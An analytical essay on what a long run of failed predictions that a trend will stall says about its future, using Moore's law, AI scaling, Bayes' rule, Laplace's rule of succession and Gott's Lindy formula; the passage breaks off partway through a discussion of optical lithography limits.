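# What a long run of failed predictions that progress will stall tells a forecaster

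## The argument from failed predictions

The argument from failed predictions is inductive. It holds that people have often predicted the end of some line of growth or progress, and each time it continued, so the next person to predict this is probably wrong too. People make this argument wherever a quantity has grown for longer than experts expected. It is especially familiar in discussions of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law*, McLellan (2016) repeats an engineers' joke that the number of people predicting the law's end also doubles every two years.

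A famous early version is the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay's 1830 review, reprinted by Econlib, of the poet Robert Southey's gloomy book about England's prospects. Macaulay recounted a century and a half of alarm about public spending and debt. The patriots of 1640 thought a million pounds a year would impoverish the country. Jonathan Swift despaired at a debt of fifty million, the pamphleteer Junius at 140 million, and the statesmen of 1783 at 240 million. Yet England had grown so much richer that, without fresh borrowing, it could have paid off the debt of 1783 several times over. Macaulay admitted that he could not prove wrong the people who thought society had reached a turning point, but he replied that "so said all who came before us."

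Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reasoned in much the same way in November 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalled the objections he had heard to scaling, the practice of making AI models larger and training them on more data with more computation. Critics had said that models could master syntax but not meaning, or a sentence but not a paragraph. The latest worries were that data would run out and that models could not reason. Each time, Amodei said, developers had found a way around the obstacle or more scaling had overcome it. He concluded that scaling would probably continue, but acknowledged that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to support this.

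Written out, the argument is short:

1. Skeptics have forecast many times that this trend would stall.
2. All of those forecasts have failed.
3. So the next forecast that it will stall will probably fail too.

A *skeptical forecast* is a prediction of the kind in the first line, and a *streak* is an unbroken run of failed skeptical forecasts about the same trend. Both premises need more care than they usually get, because it is hard to tell when a skeptical forecast has failed.

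### When a forecast has failed

A *trend* is a quantity that has kept changing in the same direction at a roughly regular rate. A *stall* is a lasting fall in that rate to well below its earlier level, so one bad year does not prove a skeptic right. Macaulay allowed for stoppages and even short reversals in England's growth, writing that "a single breaker may recede; but the tide is evidently coming in." Scott Alexander describes a clear stall, the airspeed record, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The record climbed through several generations of engine, reached about 3,500 kilometers an hour and stayed there, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

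A forecast that progress will stop cannot fail until somebody ties it to a stated measure, such as airspeed. In computing, Gai points out in *Is Moore's law dead?* that growth in the speed of a single program has slowed for separate reasons, and that some analysts mistake this for the end of Moore's law. A skeptic who predicted that single programs would stop getting faster at the old rate made a different forecast from one who predicted that chips would stop gaining transistors, and the same decade can bear out one and refute the other.

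The same thing happens with AI. In late 2024 reports spread that the gains from enlarging pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, had leveled off. CFG, a European think tank, replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pre-training is only one part of building these systems, and that it was too early to rule out rapid advances in capability. Optimists have to choose a measure too. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Suleyman (2026), Microsoft's head of AI, reports that the computation behind the largest training runs grew a trillionfold from 2010 to 2025, and infers that if this growth continues, so will progress in AI. That inference assumes that more computation will keep producing more capable systems. Computation could keep growing while each added unit improved capability less, so the failure of a forecast that computation would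 level off does not show that these returns will hold up.

People also have to choose the measure before the result comes in. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood says Moore's law survived partly because people reinterpreted it, and he thinks Amodei reinterpreted scaling laws in the same way when he later spoke of a smooth rise in AI's cognitive abilities. Skeptics can do this as easily as optimists, by waiting until one measure stalls and then saying it was the one they had meant.

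An *undated forecast* gives no time by which it should come true. In his essay on sigmoids, Alexander criticizes a slogan of this type, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-shaped curves that rise steeply and then flatten). He finds it annoying but concedes that it is true. Continued growth up to any given year can't refute the slogan, so it doesn't belong in a tally of failed predictions, although such tallies often include remarks like it.

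Other entries are warnings that something might happen, not forecasts that it will. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a patient who insists on trying an experimental drug. His doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. By then the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be harmful, and the patient's survival at the lower doses did not prove that warning wrong. Alexander is much more critical of the United Nations demographers who kept projecting that falling birth rates would flatten out, and of the energy forecasters who kept expecting solar installations to level off. I see no inconsistency, because the demographers and energy forecasters predicted a particular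 curve for a particular measure, and the data did not follow it.

A forecast can also be too pessimistic without predicting that progress will stall. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The forecast had a stated measure and a date, and it was badly wrong, but the error was about speed. Williams distinguishes doubts about the speed and scale of AI's effects from confident claims that the technology is about to hit a wall.

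### The person, the reason and the trend

If a skeptical forecast fails on its own measure and by its own date, the failure could be evidence about the person who made it, the reason they gave, or the trend itself.

In a hypothetical example, a port's traffic has grown 6 percent a year for decades. In 2015 a harbor engineer, Ines, forecasts that growth will drop below 1 percent by 2020 and stay there, because silt is closing the channel to large ships. In 2020 traffic is still growing at 6 percent. The lesson from her failed forecast depends on what happened in the channel.

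Ines's forecast could have failed for several reasons, and a tally of failed forecasts would record the same single failure for each. She may have misread her depth charts when there was never much silt. Then her next survey deserves less trust, but the port's prospects are about what they seemed before her forecast. The channel may have silted up as she predicted, but shippers switched to smaller boats making more trips. Then she is a good surveyor who was wrong about what silt does to trade, and the port has overcome a real obstacle, which is some evidence that it can overcome others. Or the silt may be building up just as she measured it, and an expensive dredging in 2019 delayed the problem by three years. Then her date was wrong but her reason is still sound, and a merchant who knows about the silt should think a stall in the next few years more likely than a merchant who has never heard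 of it would.

Macaulay's review mixes these kinds of evidence. He calls Southey "no prophet" and mentions two of his failed political forecasts, one about laws that imposed a religious test for office and one about the admission of Catholics to Parliament. Those errors count against Southey but have almost no bearing on whether England would go on getting richer. The debt alarms came from different speakers across several generations, so the list discredits nobody in particular. It is evidence against the reasoning that a debt of such a size must ruin the country, and it supports the trend of growing national wealth.

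When a skeptic gives a reason that others can check, checking it is usually better than counting the skeptic's past mistakes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make conflicting claims about rocks without giving reasons, a listener does well to believe the geologist. Once they explain their reasoning, the listener can judge the arguments, and the speakers' standing matters less. Similarly, the fact that earlier critics were wrong about paragraphs does not refute the worry that AI developers will run out of data, because that is a separate question and may have a different answer.

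### The weak conclusion and the strong one

A streak of failed predictions supports the weak conclusion that the skeptics who made them deserve less weight. Alexander gives the example of a pundit who wrongly announces Fidel Castro's imminent death. The pundit's error is no reason to expect Castro to live longer than an actuarial table indicates, so the right response is to ignore the pundit and use the table. How quickly to lose trust in a forecaster depends on how confident the forecast was. Alexander imagines a Penny Panic who warns before every election that the winners will set up a dictatorship. A single term without a dictatorship should greatly reduce trust in her if she put the chance at 98 percent, but very little if she put it at 2 percent.

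This argument can lower the probability of a stall only so far. In a 2011 post, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, Alexander considers claims that people tend to make whether or not they are true. Hearing such a claim again is little or no evidence for it, so a listener who had been impressed should return to the probability they gave it beforehand, but not go below it. Similarly, discrediting every skeptic can undo the effect of their warnings, but it cannot by itself make a stall less likely than it seemed before any of them spoke.

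A commenter under the post notes an exception: when a habitual liar says something, that is evidence that the opposite is true. But a skeptic who forecasts a stall every year would do so whether or not a stall was coming, so the forecast isn't evidence for or against one.

The strong conclusion is that the trend is now more likely to continue than it seemed before the run of failed predictions. The obvious evidence for this is the extra years of growth, but those years would be in the data even if no one had predicted a stall. If ten engineers had all forecast that the port would stall by 2020, there would be ten failed predictions but still only five years of traffic data. Counting the failed predictions as well as the years of growth counts much of the same evidence twice.

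The obstacles that skeptics named are a better source of evidence. Another commenter under the 2011 post observes that when many motivated people search for evidence and find very little, the evidence probably is not there. Skeptics of a trend are motivated to find whatever will stop it. If they have looked hard, and each obstacle they named has been overcome, then perhaps there is no obstacle close by that could not be overcome. This is the best reading of Amodei's version of the argument, and it has some force. But its strength depends on how well the skeptics chose their obstacles, and it assumes that the same sort of ingenuity will overcome the next one.

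Anyone who draws the strong conclusion is lowering their estimate of the *hazard rate*, the probability that a trend stalls in the next period given that it has not stalled yet. But the hazard rate can rise as a streak gets longer. Castro's chance of dying went up every year that the pundits were wrong, and the drug became more dangerous with every dose that did no harm. Alexander contrasts these with Penny's elections, where nothing makes the chance of dictatorship rise from one term to the next. A trend approaching a physical limit resembles the drug, so the weak conclusion can be right about it even when the strong one is wrong.

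Forecasters could also use an actuarial table for Castro, but most trends have nothing as good. The nearest substitute is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in a class of comparable cases, which forecasters call the *reference class*. For Castro the class was men of his age. For the number of transistors on a chip it might be all industrial technologies, or only those that had already grown exponentially for decades, and the two classes could have quite different base rates. Another Astral Codex Ten essay, about people who cite old fears of coffee to dismiss new fears of AI, explains why a handful of examples is not enough. Anyone who dismisses claims of impossibility because past ones failed has to show that the failures outnumber the successes, and some past claims were right, such as the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. It also matters whether somebody picked the examples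 because they fit.

Neither conclusion implies that the trend will never stop. If a trend has a constant 5 percent chance of ending each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a hundred. The optimists quoted most often tend to accept this. Amodei said in the same interview that improvement "could just stop at some point for a reason we don't understand." According to Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, in 2012 even industry optimists, including Gordon Moore, thought there could be trouble in about a decade.

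Five histories help judge the argument because the skeptics fared differently in each. Moore's law slowed on some measures and not on others, the skeptics about oil were partly right, and the limit that Thomas Malthus described had held for centuries before he wrote about it. The optimists' forecasts kept failing for fusion power, and predictions that progress in artificial intelligence will stall have kept failing so far.

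## How much a failed prediction should change a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks one hypothesis three times as probable as another gives it odds of 3 to 1. When evidence comes in, they multiply those odds by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the one hypothesis than under the other:

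new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether a trend is fragile or robust, and a prediction that it would stall then fails. If that failure was nearly as probable for a fragile trend as for a robust one, the Bayes factor is close to 1, and the forecaster's odds should hardly change.

### How confident the forecast was

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on dismissing cautious people, Scott Alexander discusses commentators who concluded that people who feared escalation in Ukraine were wrong, because Vladimir Putin had not started a world war over any of the new weapons the United States had sent so far. Alexander compares two theories. The first is that each new weapon brings a 2 percent chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and the second is that the chance is zero. He starts them at even odds and supposes that three new weapons arrive without a nuclear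 strike. The probability of that is 0.98³, or 0.94, under the first theory and 1 under the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.94, which lowers the probability of the first theory from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. It would take about 34 deliveries without a strike to bring its odds down to 1 to 2.

A forecaster who had put the chance at 90 percent each time would lose much more credibility. If that forecast was right, the probability of three misses in a row was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so even odds that it was right become 1 to 1,000. Alexander applies this to Penny Panic and her warnings of dictatorship. Suppose a listener thinks the danger is close to zero but gives Penny's 90 percent equal weight. The listener's estimate starts at 45 percent and should be 0.09 percent after three ordinary elections.

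A tally of failed predictions would show three misses in both cases. Yet someone who correctly puts the risk at 2 percent each time will see nothing happen three times in a row in 94 cases out of 100. Most skeptics of a trend give no probability, so their audience has to guess how much a miss should count against them. Three misses cut the odds that the skeptic is right to about a third of their earlier value if "this is about to end" meant 30 percent, and to a thousandth if it meant 90 percent.

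### Laplace's rule of succession

People who count failed predictions without asking how confident each one was are using something close to the *rule of succession*, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened on all n occasions so far, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen on the next. If ten skeptical forecasts have all failed, the probability that the next will fail too is 11/12, or 92 percent. For the chip-industry analyst Dan Hutcheson's tally of 38 to 0 for Moore's law, it is 39/40.

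Let p be the unknown chance that a skeptical forecast fails, and assume that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

1. For any particular p, the chance that n forecasts in a row all fail is pⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is the integral of pⁿ from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(n + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the chance that n + 1 forecasts in a row all fail is 1/(n + 2).
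3. The chance that the next one fails, given that the first n did, is the second number divided by the first: (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule supports less confidence about the distant future. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that after n failures, the chance that every forecast up to the Nth will fail is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After ten failures, the chance that the next ten also fail is 11/21, only slightly better than even, and the chance that the streak never ends is zero. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant that gives an endless streak a positive probability (*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). That might suit a law of physics, but few people expect a trend in industry or technology to last forever.

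Laplace's rule depends on four assumptions:

- Every forecast has the same chance of failing.
- For anyone who knew that chance, the result of one forecast would be no guide to the result of another.
- Before any results come in, every value of the chance is equally likely.
- Nobody has any other relevant knowledge.

Laplace calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, based only on its having risen every day for 5,000 years. Critics ridiculed him for it, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds were far greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

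The equal starting chances also fit skeptical forecasts poorly, because they imply that the first person to predict the end of a healthy trend has a 50 percent chance of being right.

Overlapping forecasts break the second assumption. The ten engineers who forecast that a port's traffic would stall by 2020 must all be right or all be wrong, because one outcome settles all ten forecasts. The rule gives 11/12 if their forecasts are entered as ten failures, but there was only one trial, for which the rule gives 2/3. Staggering the dates only partly helps. Five-year forecasts made in 2015 and 2016 have four years in common, and a stall in 2018 would have proved both right.

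Another problem arises if the engineers read each other's work. An eleventh engineer who repeats the argument about silt adds a forecast to the tally but no new test of the argument. Another may have studied why the earlier forecasts failed and therefore chosen a later date or a more serious obstacle. That forecast may be more likely to come true than the others, contrary to the first assumption.

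Counting years instead of forecasts avoids these difficulties, but the answer then depends on how the time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. The earthquakes are the same in each case, so the answer should not depend on the length of the trials. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the limit of infinitely short trials, where the chance of at least t more quiet years after T quiet years is T/(T + t).

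### What the trend's own history shows

A forecaster can ask more directly how the years of growth bear on the hazard rate, the trend's chance of stalling in the next year. Suppose the forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5 percent or 20 percent a year, which makes the expected rate 12.5 percent. Ten years then pass without a stall. The probability of that is 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) if the rate is 5 percent and 0.11 (0.80¹⁰) if it is 20 percent. The Bayes factor is about 5.6 in favor of the lower rate, which now has a probability of 85 percent. The expected rate falls to about 7.3 percent.

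That is a large change, and the calculation hasn't yet included any failed predictions. If 300 people also predicted a stall during those ten years, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis is the chance of ten years without a stall multiplied by the chance that 300 people would predict one during such a decade. The second number is the same under both hypotheses, and cancels out, if people predict the end of robust trends as readily as the end of fragile ones. The Bayes factor is then still 5.6 however many people predicted a stall, so a long list of failed predictions matters mainly because it shows that the trend has lasted a long time.

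### When skeptics add information

The cancellation fails if skeptics know something that the trend data do not show, and a failed prediction can then leave the expected hazard higher than if no one had made it. Suppose that people who study an industry closely are twice as likely to predict a stall when the hazard is 20 percent as when it is 5 percent. One such prediction is a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of the higher hazard. Ten years without a stall give a factor of 5.6 in favor of the lower hazard, so together they favor the lower hazard by a factor of 2.8. The expected hazard is then 9.0 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after the same ten years without the prediction.

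Several informed skeptics count for more than one, but usually for much less than their number suggests. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives a formula for the case where the experts are equally good and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Together, N of them are worth

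N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent experts, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 and 300 are worth just under 2. In the example above, 300 skeptics would then supply a Bayes factor of about 4 for the higher hazard, and the expected hazard after ten years without a stall would be about 11 percent.

Kahn also used simulations with up to ten experts to test the effect of ignoring the correlation between them. A method that treated the experts as independent did as well as any other when they were independent, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose.

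How much skeptics are worth hearing thus depends on how much they know that others don't. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) makes the related point that averaging forecasts gives proper weight to the information everyone shares but too little to what only one forecaster knows. Fifty analysts who have looked at the same public chart of a trend add little to the chart, but an engineer who has measured the depth of the channel may add a good deal.

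Private knowledge can also make a failed forecast stronger evidence for the trend. Suppose that silt closed the port's channel to large ships in the tenth year, as the harbor engineer Ines had warned, and that traffic kept growing on smaller boats. A merchant with only the traffic figures would count this as an ordinary year, which a fragile port with a 20 percent hazard gets through 80 percent of the time. A merchant who has talked to Ines knows the year was much harder. If a fragile port had only a 30 percent chance of getting through it, and a robust one 90 percent, the Bayes factor for the whole decade rises from 5.6 to about 14. The extra evidence comes from growth despite one real obstacle, and it would be the same if fifty other engineers had also warned about the silt.

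### Constant, falling and rising hazards

In the example with two possible hazards, the estimate fell from 12.5 percent to 7.3 percent, although the trend's true hazard never changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) illustrates how this can happen with a radioactive particle of unknown type. The particle does not get sturdier with age, but the longer it lasts, the more confident an observer can be that it is one of the stable types.

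If the hazard is constant and the forecaster already knows it, past survival gives no reason to change the forecast. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) found that among even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and cattle, how long a species had existed made no difference to its chance of extinction. But even with a constant hazard, the chance that the event has already happened grows with the time since anyone last checked. Alexander admits he overlooked this in 2024, when he dismissed talk that Joe Biden had dementia because similar claims had looked false in 2020 and 2022. He later reasoned that an old man has about a 4 percent chance of developing dementia each year, so after two years without attention to the question, the chance that Biden had developed it in that time was about 8 percent.

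The hazard itself can also fall over time. A young company may learn from each crisis, and a young industry may gather customers and money that help it through the next one. The hazard can also rise, as it does for a machine that wears out. A 1979 model of human mortality, which *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) develops further, adds together a risk that falls after birth, a constant background risk and a risk that grows exponentially with age. After sixty years of survival, the risk is lower than it was at the start under the first pattern, unchanged under the second and higher under the third. Forecasters often can't tell from the record alone which pattern applies.

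### Gott's formula and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last from its age alone. He thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If nothing was special about the moment of his visit, Gott reasoned, there was a 50 percent chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall would have three times its age left at the start of that period and a third of its age left at the end, so it had a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should assume their own position is not special until they have evidence otherwise.

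For a trend of age T, the formula is

P(lasting at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more exactly when the present falls in the first T/(T + t) of its whole life. If the present is equally likely to be any moment of that life, the probability of this is T/(T + t). A 60-year-old trend therefore has a 60/70, or 86 percent, chance of lasting ten more years, and an even chance of lasting another 60. Sevilla and Erdil reached the same formula by dividing time into ever shorter intervals.

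Gott's formula is an exact version of the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The writer Nassim Taleb, who popularized the effect, would expect a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. Taleb thought such things grow sturdier under stress, but Ord shows that uncertainty about the hazard rate is enough to produce the effect even if they don't.

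The formula has a good record, but its predictions are imprecise. Gott usually states them as 95 percent ranges, which run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. Ord reports that of 44 Broadway plays running when the 1993 paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all of them within the range. In *Space Longevity*, Gott gives a success rate of 94.55 percent for 313 world leaders in power on the same day. But for a trend that is 60 years old, the range runs from a year and a half to 2,340 years, which is too wide to be useful to an investor even if such ranges are right 95 percent of the time.

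Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that the argument stops working once the observer knows the age. About half of a random group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't mean that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. That chance is the proportion of twelve-year-old dogs that reach 24, which depends on how long dogs live, not on when someone asks. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and chose the six that were older than ten. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at 2 to 1 odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

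Caves accepts the formula only for something with no identifiable time scale, where the observer has no more reason to expect it to last for minutes than for centuries. The philosophers Monton and Kierland defend Gott on much the same ground in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that began spouting minutes ago and another that has spouted for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to last longer. Monton and Kierland agree that the formula gives absurd answers for marriages, because people know roughly how long marriages last. It also fails for an observer who arrives at a moment chosen for its place in the process, such as a guest at a wedding. Monton had earlier co-written a paper against Gott, *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), but in 2005 he added a note saying he now thought Gott was mostly right.

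The defense is persuasive for geysers but has limited use for most trends. Unlike the visitor to the geyser park, people who argue about Moore's law know that the size of atoms limits how small transistors can get, and people who argue about oil know something about how much is in the ground. They also have to decide when the trend began. If a 60-year-old trend now depends on a ten-year-old technique, the formula gives an 86 percent chance of ten more years when applied to the trend and 50 percent when applied to the technique.

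Even when forecasters don't know the hazard, the answer depends heavily on which hazards they thought possible at the start. The table gives the chance of a stall in the next year, first for the forecaster who thought the hazard was either 5 or 20 percent, and then according to Gott's formula.

| Years without a stall | Hazard of 5% or 20% | Gott's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 9.1% |
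| 20 | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 60 | 5.0% | 1.6% |

After 60 years the first forecaster is practically certain that the hazard is 5 percent, and gives the trend a 60 percent chance of lasting another ten years. Gott's formula gives 86 percent from the same data. The estimate in the middle column can't fall below 5 percent because the forecaster never considered a lower hazard. More generally, Ord notes that the Lindy effect fades in the long run unless the hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who relies on a 60-year streak to put the risk below 2 percent a year must already have considered such a durable trend a serious possibility.

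Ord adds that an estimate can be right on average and still be bad. If people guessed every year that each person's remaining life would equal their present age, half of the guesses would be too high and half too low, but the guesses would be far off for most infants and most of the elderly.

### When the hazard rises

Ord finds that the Lindy effect can hold even when the hazard is rising, if the rise is gradual enough and its scale is uncertain enough. The effect disappears when the hazard grows exponentially, as it does in human old age. Alexander's story of a patient who kept raising his dose of an experimental drug illustrates this failure.

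Suppose the doctor believes that the lethal dose is between 50 and 5,000 milligrams, and is equally likely to lie in any doubling of the dose within that range. The chance that 100 milligrams will kill the patient is then 15 percent. If he survives, the doctor can rule out a lethal dose of 100 or less, and the chance that 250 will kill him is 23 percent. If he keeps surviving, the chance is 23 percent again for 500, and 30 percent for 1,000, the dose that killed him. Each survival is evidence that the drug is safer than the doctor feared. But the fourth dose is twice as dangerous as the first, because each dose is higher than any he has survived and less of the range is left. If all four doses had been 100 milligrams, surviving the first would have been good evidence that he would survive the rest.

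Exponential growth is like the increasing doses. A quantity that doubles every few years keeps reaching levels nobody has tried before, and its past growth shows only that the lower levels were possible. How worrying this is depends on whether there is a known limit. The danger to the patient rose because the doctor was sure that 5,000 milligrams would kill anyone. Without a known upper limit, the same reasoning would not make the risk rise from one doubling to the next.

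A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked Alexander when a person who keeps expecting something should conclude that it isn't coming. Another reader answered with the example of an event that has a 99 percent chance of happening within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, the chance that it will ever happen is still 98 percent. That chance falls to about half only after 990 days, and by then the chance that it will happen the next day has risen from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. In the same way, a run of failed predictions can make it more probable that a trend will never stall, while also making a stall in the next year more probable than it was at the start.

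A long enough streak can refute even a theory in which the hazard rises over time. Alexander replied to his readers that if Fidel Castro had lived to 110, this should barely have raised anyone's estimate of the probability that he was immortal, because an ordinary mortal has some chance of reaching that age. If he had lived to 150, it would have been hard to keep believing he was an ordinary mortal, since they have almost no chance of living that long. Similarly, a streak refutes the skeptics of a trend only if it runs well past the point where their theory made continued growth very improbable, and they have to say where that point is.

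## Moore's law and the limits of chip-making

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips. *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he mainly wanted to persuade doubters that chips had a future, and that he did not expect his prediction to be very precise.

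Moore's argument was about cost. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, but only up to a point, because crowded chips were more likely to have a defect and be scrapped. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was rising as manufacturing improved. Moore plotted the most complex products of each year, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with 50 or 60 components in 1965. The number of components had roughly doubled every year. He extended that trend for ten years and predicted chips with about 65,000 components by 1975.

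Moore himself had been a skeptic a year earlier. At a 1964 conference, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted that within ten years manufacturers would fit 250,000 logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a computer) on one wafer (the silicon disc from which they cut chips). Moore, whose team was struggling to make a handful, thought the prediction was ridiculous. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly quotes Moore's later admission that the industry achieved what Knowles predicted.

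By 1975 the most complex chip, a new type of memory, had about 32,000 components, half the number Moore had predicted by extrapolating roughly a thousandfold. Progress had come from larger chips, smaller components, and the removal of wasted space. Moore called the last of these "cleverness" and credited it with about half of the gains. The new memory chips had no wasted space left, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. He didn't expect this until about 1980, because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was preparing larger chips of the same type. Those chips turned out to lose data when stray radiation hit them, and Intel never sold them as memories. The slowdown came at once instead of in 1980.

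Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years for decades. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's "Law" prevails for 50 years*, the largest processors went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 8 billion in 2015. That is growth of 41 percent a year.

Growth in the number of components per chip, the measure Moore used, fell from 100 percent a year to about 41 percent and stayed there. That is a stall by any ordinary standard, and Moore predicted it in his 1975 revision of the law, though he got the date wrong. People usually treat the revision as a refinement. Hardly anyone counts the slowdown as a success for the skeptics, because the industry went on to call the slower rate Moore's law.

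### Forecasts of the law's end

Mark Bohr of Intel used to joke that the end of Moore's law was always ten years away. Kelly's essay collects several forecasts of that end. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, documents an influential forecast about optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, made a forecast about cost in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes a forecast whose date has not yet arrived.

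| Year | Forecaster | Forecast and reason | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Gordon Moore | Doubling will slow to every two years by about 1980, because chips have no wasted space left | Right, but the slowdown came at once | Moore |
| 1977 | Lithography experts | Light cannot print details finer than about 1.44 microns, because of its wavelength and the size of lenses | Wrong | Henderson |
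| 1978 | IBM scientists | The law has ten years left | Wrong | The Technium |
| 1988 | IBM | The law has ten years left | Wrong | The Technium |
| 1995 | Gordon Moore | Conventional optics will go no further than 0.18 microns, because materials absorb the shorter wavelengths needed | Wrong | Moore |
| 2009 | Len Jelinek, industry forecaster | The law will cease to drive chip manufacturing after 2014 | Too vague to score | The Technium |
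| 2009 | Carl Anderson, IBM | The end is at hand, because exponential growth always ends, as it did for railroads | No date to check | The Technium |
| 2015 | Chris Mack | Transistors may stop getting cheaper about now, because lithography costs are rising | In dispute | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2020 | Paolo Gargini, head of the industry's roadmap | Lithography will reach its limit around 2029, and makers will then have to stack transistors | Still open | The Chip Letter |

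The forecasts concern at least four different things: the number of components on a chip, the fineness of the printing, the cost of a transistor and the law's influence on the industry. Kelly gives no reasons for the IBM forecasts, so his list doesn't show whether the second repeated the argument of the first. In his 1995 forecast, Moore admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level," but he thought that this time the problem lay in the materials themselves.

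Dan Hutcheson, the analyst with the 38-to-0 record, specialized in rebutting forecasts like these, according to a 2021 biography from AVS, a scientific society. The record appears in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, under excerpts from an article he wrote in 2004. But he probably claimed the 38 wins in about 2017, because he remarks on the same page that a permanent rise in the cost of storing a bit, which he discussed in 1996, "still hasn't happened after 21 years."

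The rule of succession gives the next such forecast a 97.5 percent chance of failing, which is much too high. Hutcheson does not list the 38 forecasts, so nobody can check which measures and dates they named, and many must have overlapped. If skeptics typically predicted that the law would end within ten years, the four decades before 2017 contained only four separate tests, and the rule gives 5/6, or 83 percent. Hutcheson also chose which of his opponents' forecasts to count. The tally would look different if it included Moore's 1975 forecast, or any prediction that processors would stop getting faster at the old rate.

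The law's shifting definition is another problem. A 2017 article from Sandia National Laboratories, *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again*, describes the law as an idea that changes with the industry and so cannot end. If that is right, forecasts of its end will always fail, and their failure is no evidence about chips.

In October 2025, after championing Moore's law for more than 40 years, Hutcheson argued in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that the cost of silicon was now rising faster than the number of transistors that makers could fit on it. Because he had long rejected claims that the law was ending, his claim is much stronger evidence than the same one from a perennial pessimist, but anyone applying the rule mechanically would give both a 2.5 percent chance.

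### How optical lithography passed its limit

The lithography forecast of 1977 is especially instructive because the skeptics used a formula and Henderson recorded the numbers they put into it. Henderson, a business scholar at MIT, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every project to develop a commercial lithography machine between 1962 and 1986.

To print a circuit, a manufacturer coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and projects the image of a patterned mask onto it. The exposed resist comes off, and what remains serves as a stencil for the next step. The Rayleigh formula gives the smallest detail that the machine can print:

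smallest detail = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The *numerical aperture* describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The constant k depends on the lens, the resist and how well the manufacturer controls the process. To get finer detail, a manufacturer can shorten the wavelength, increase the aperture or reduce k.

The experts of 1977 reasoned as follows:

1. The numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167.
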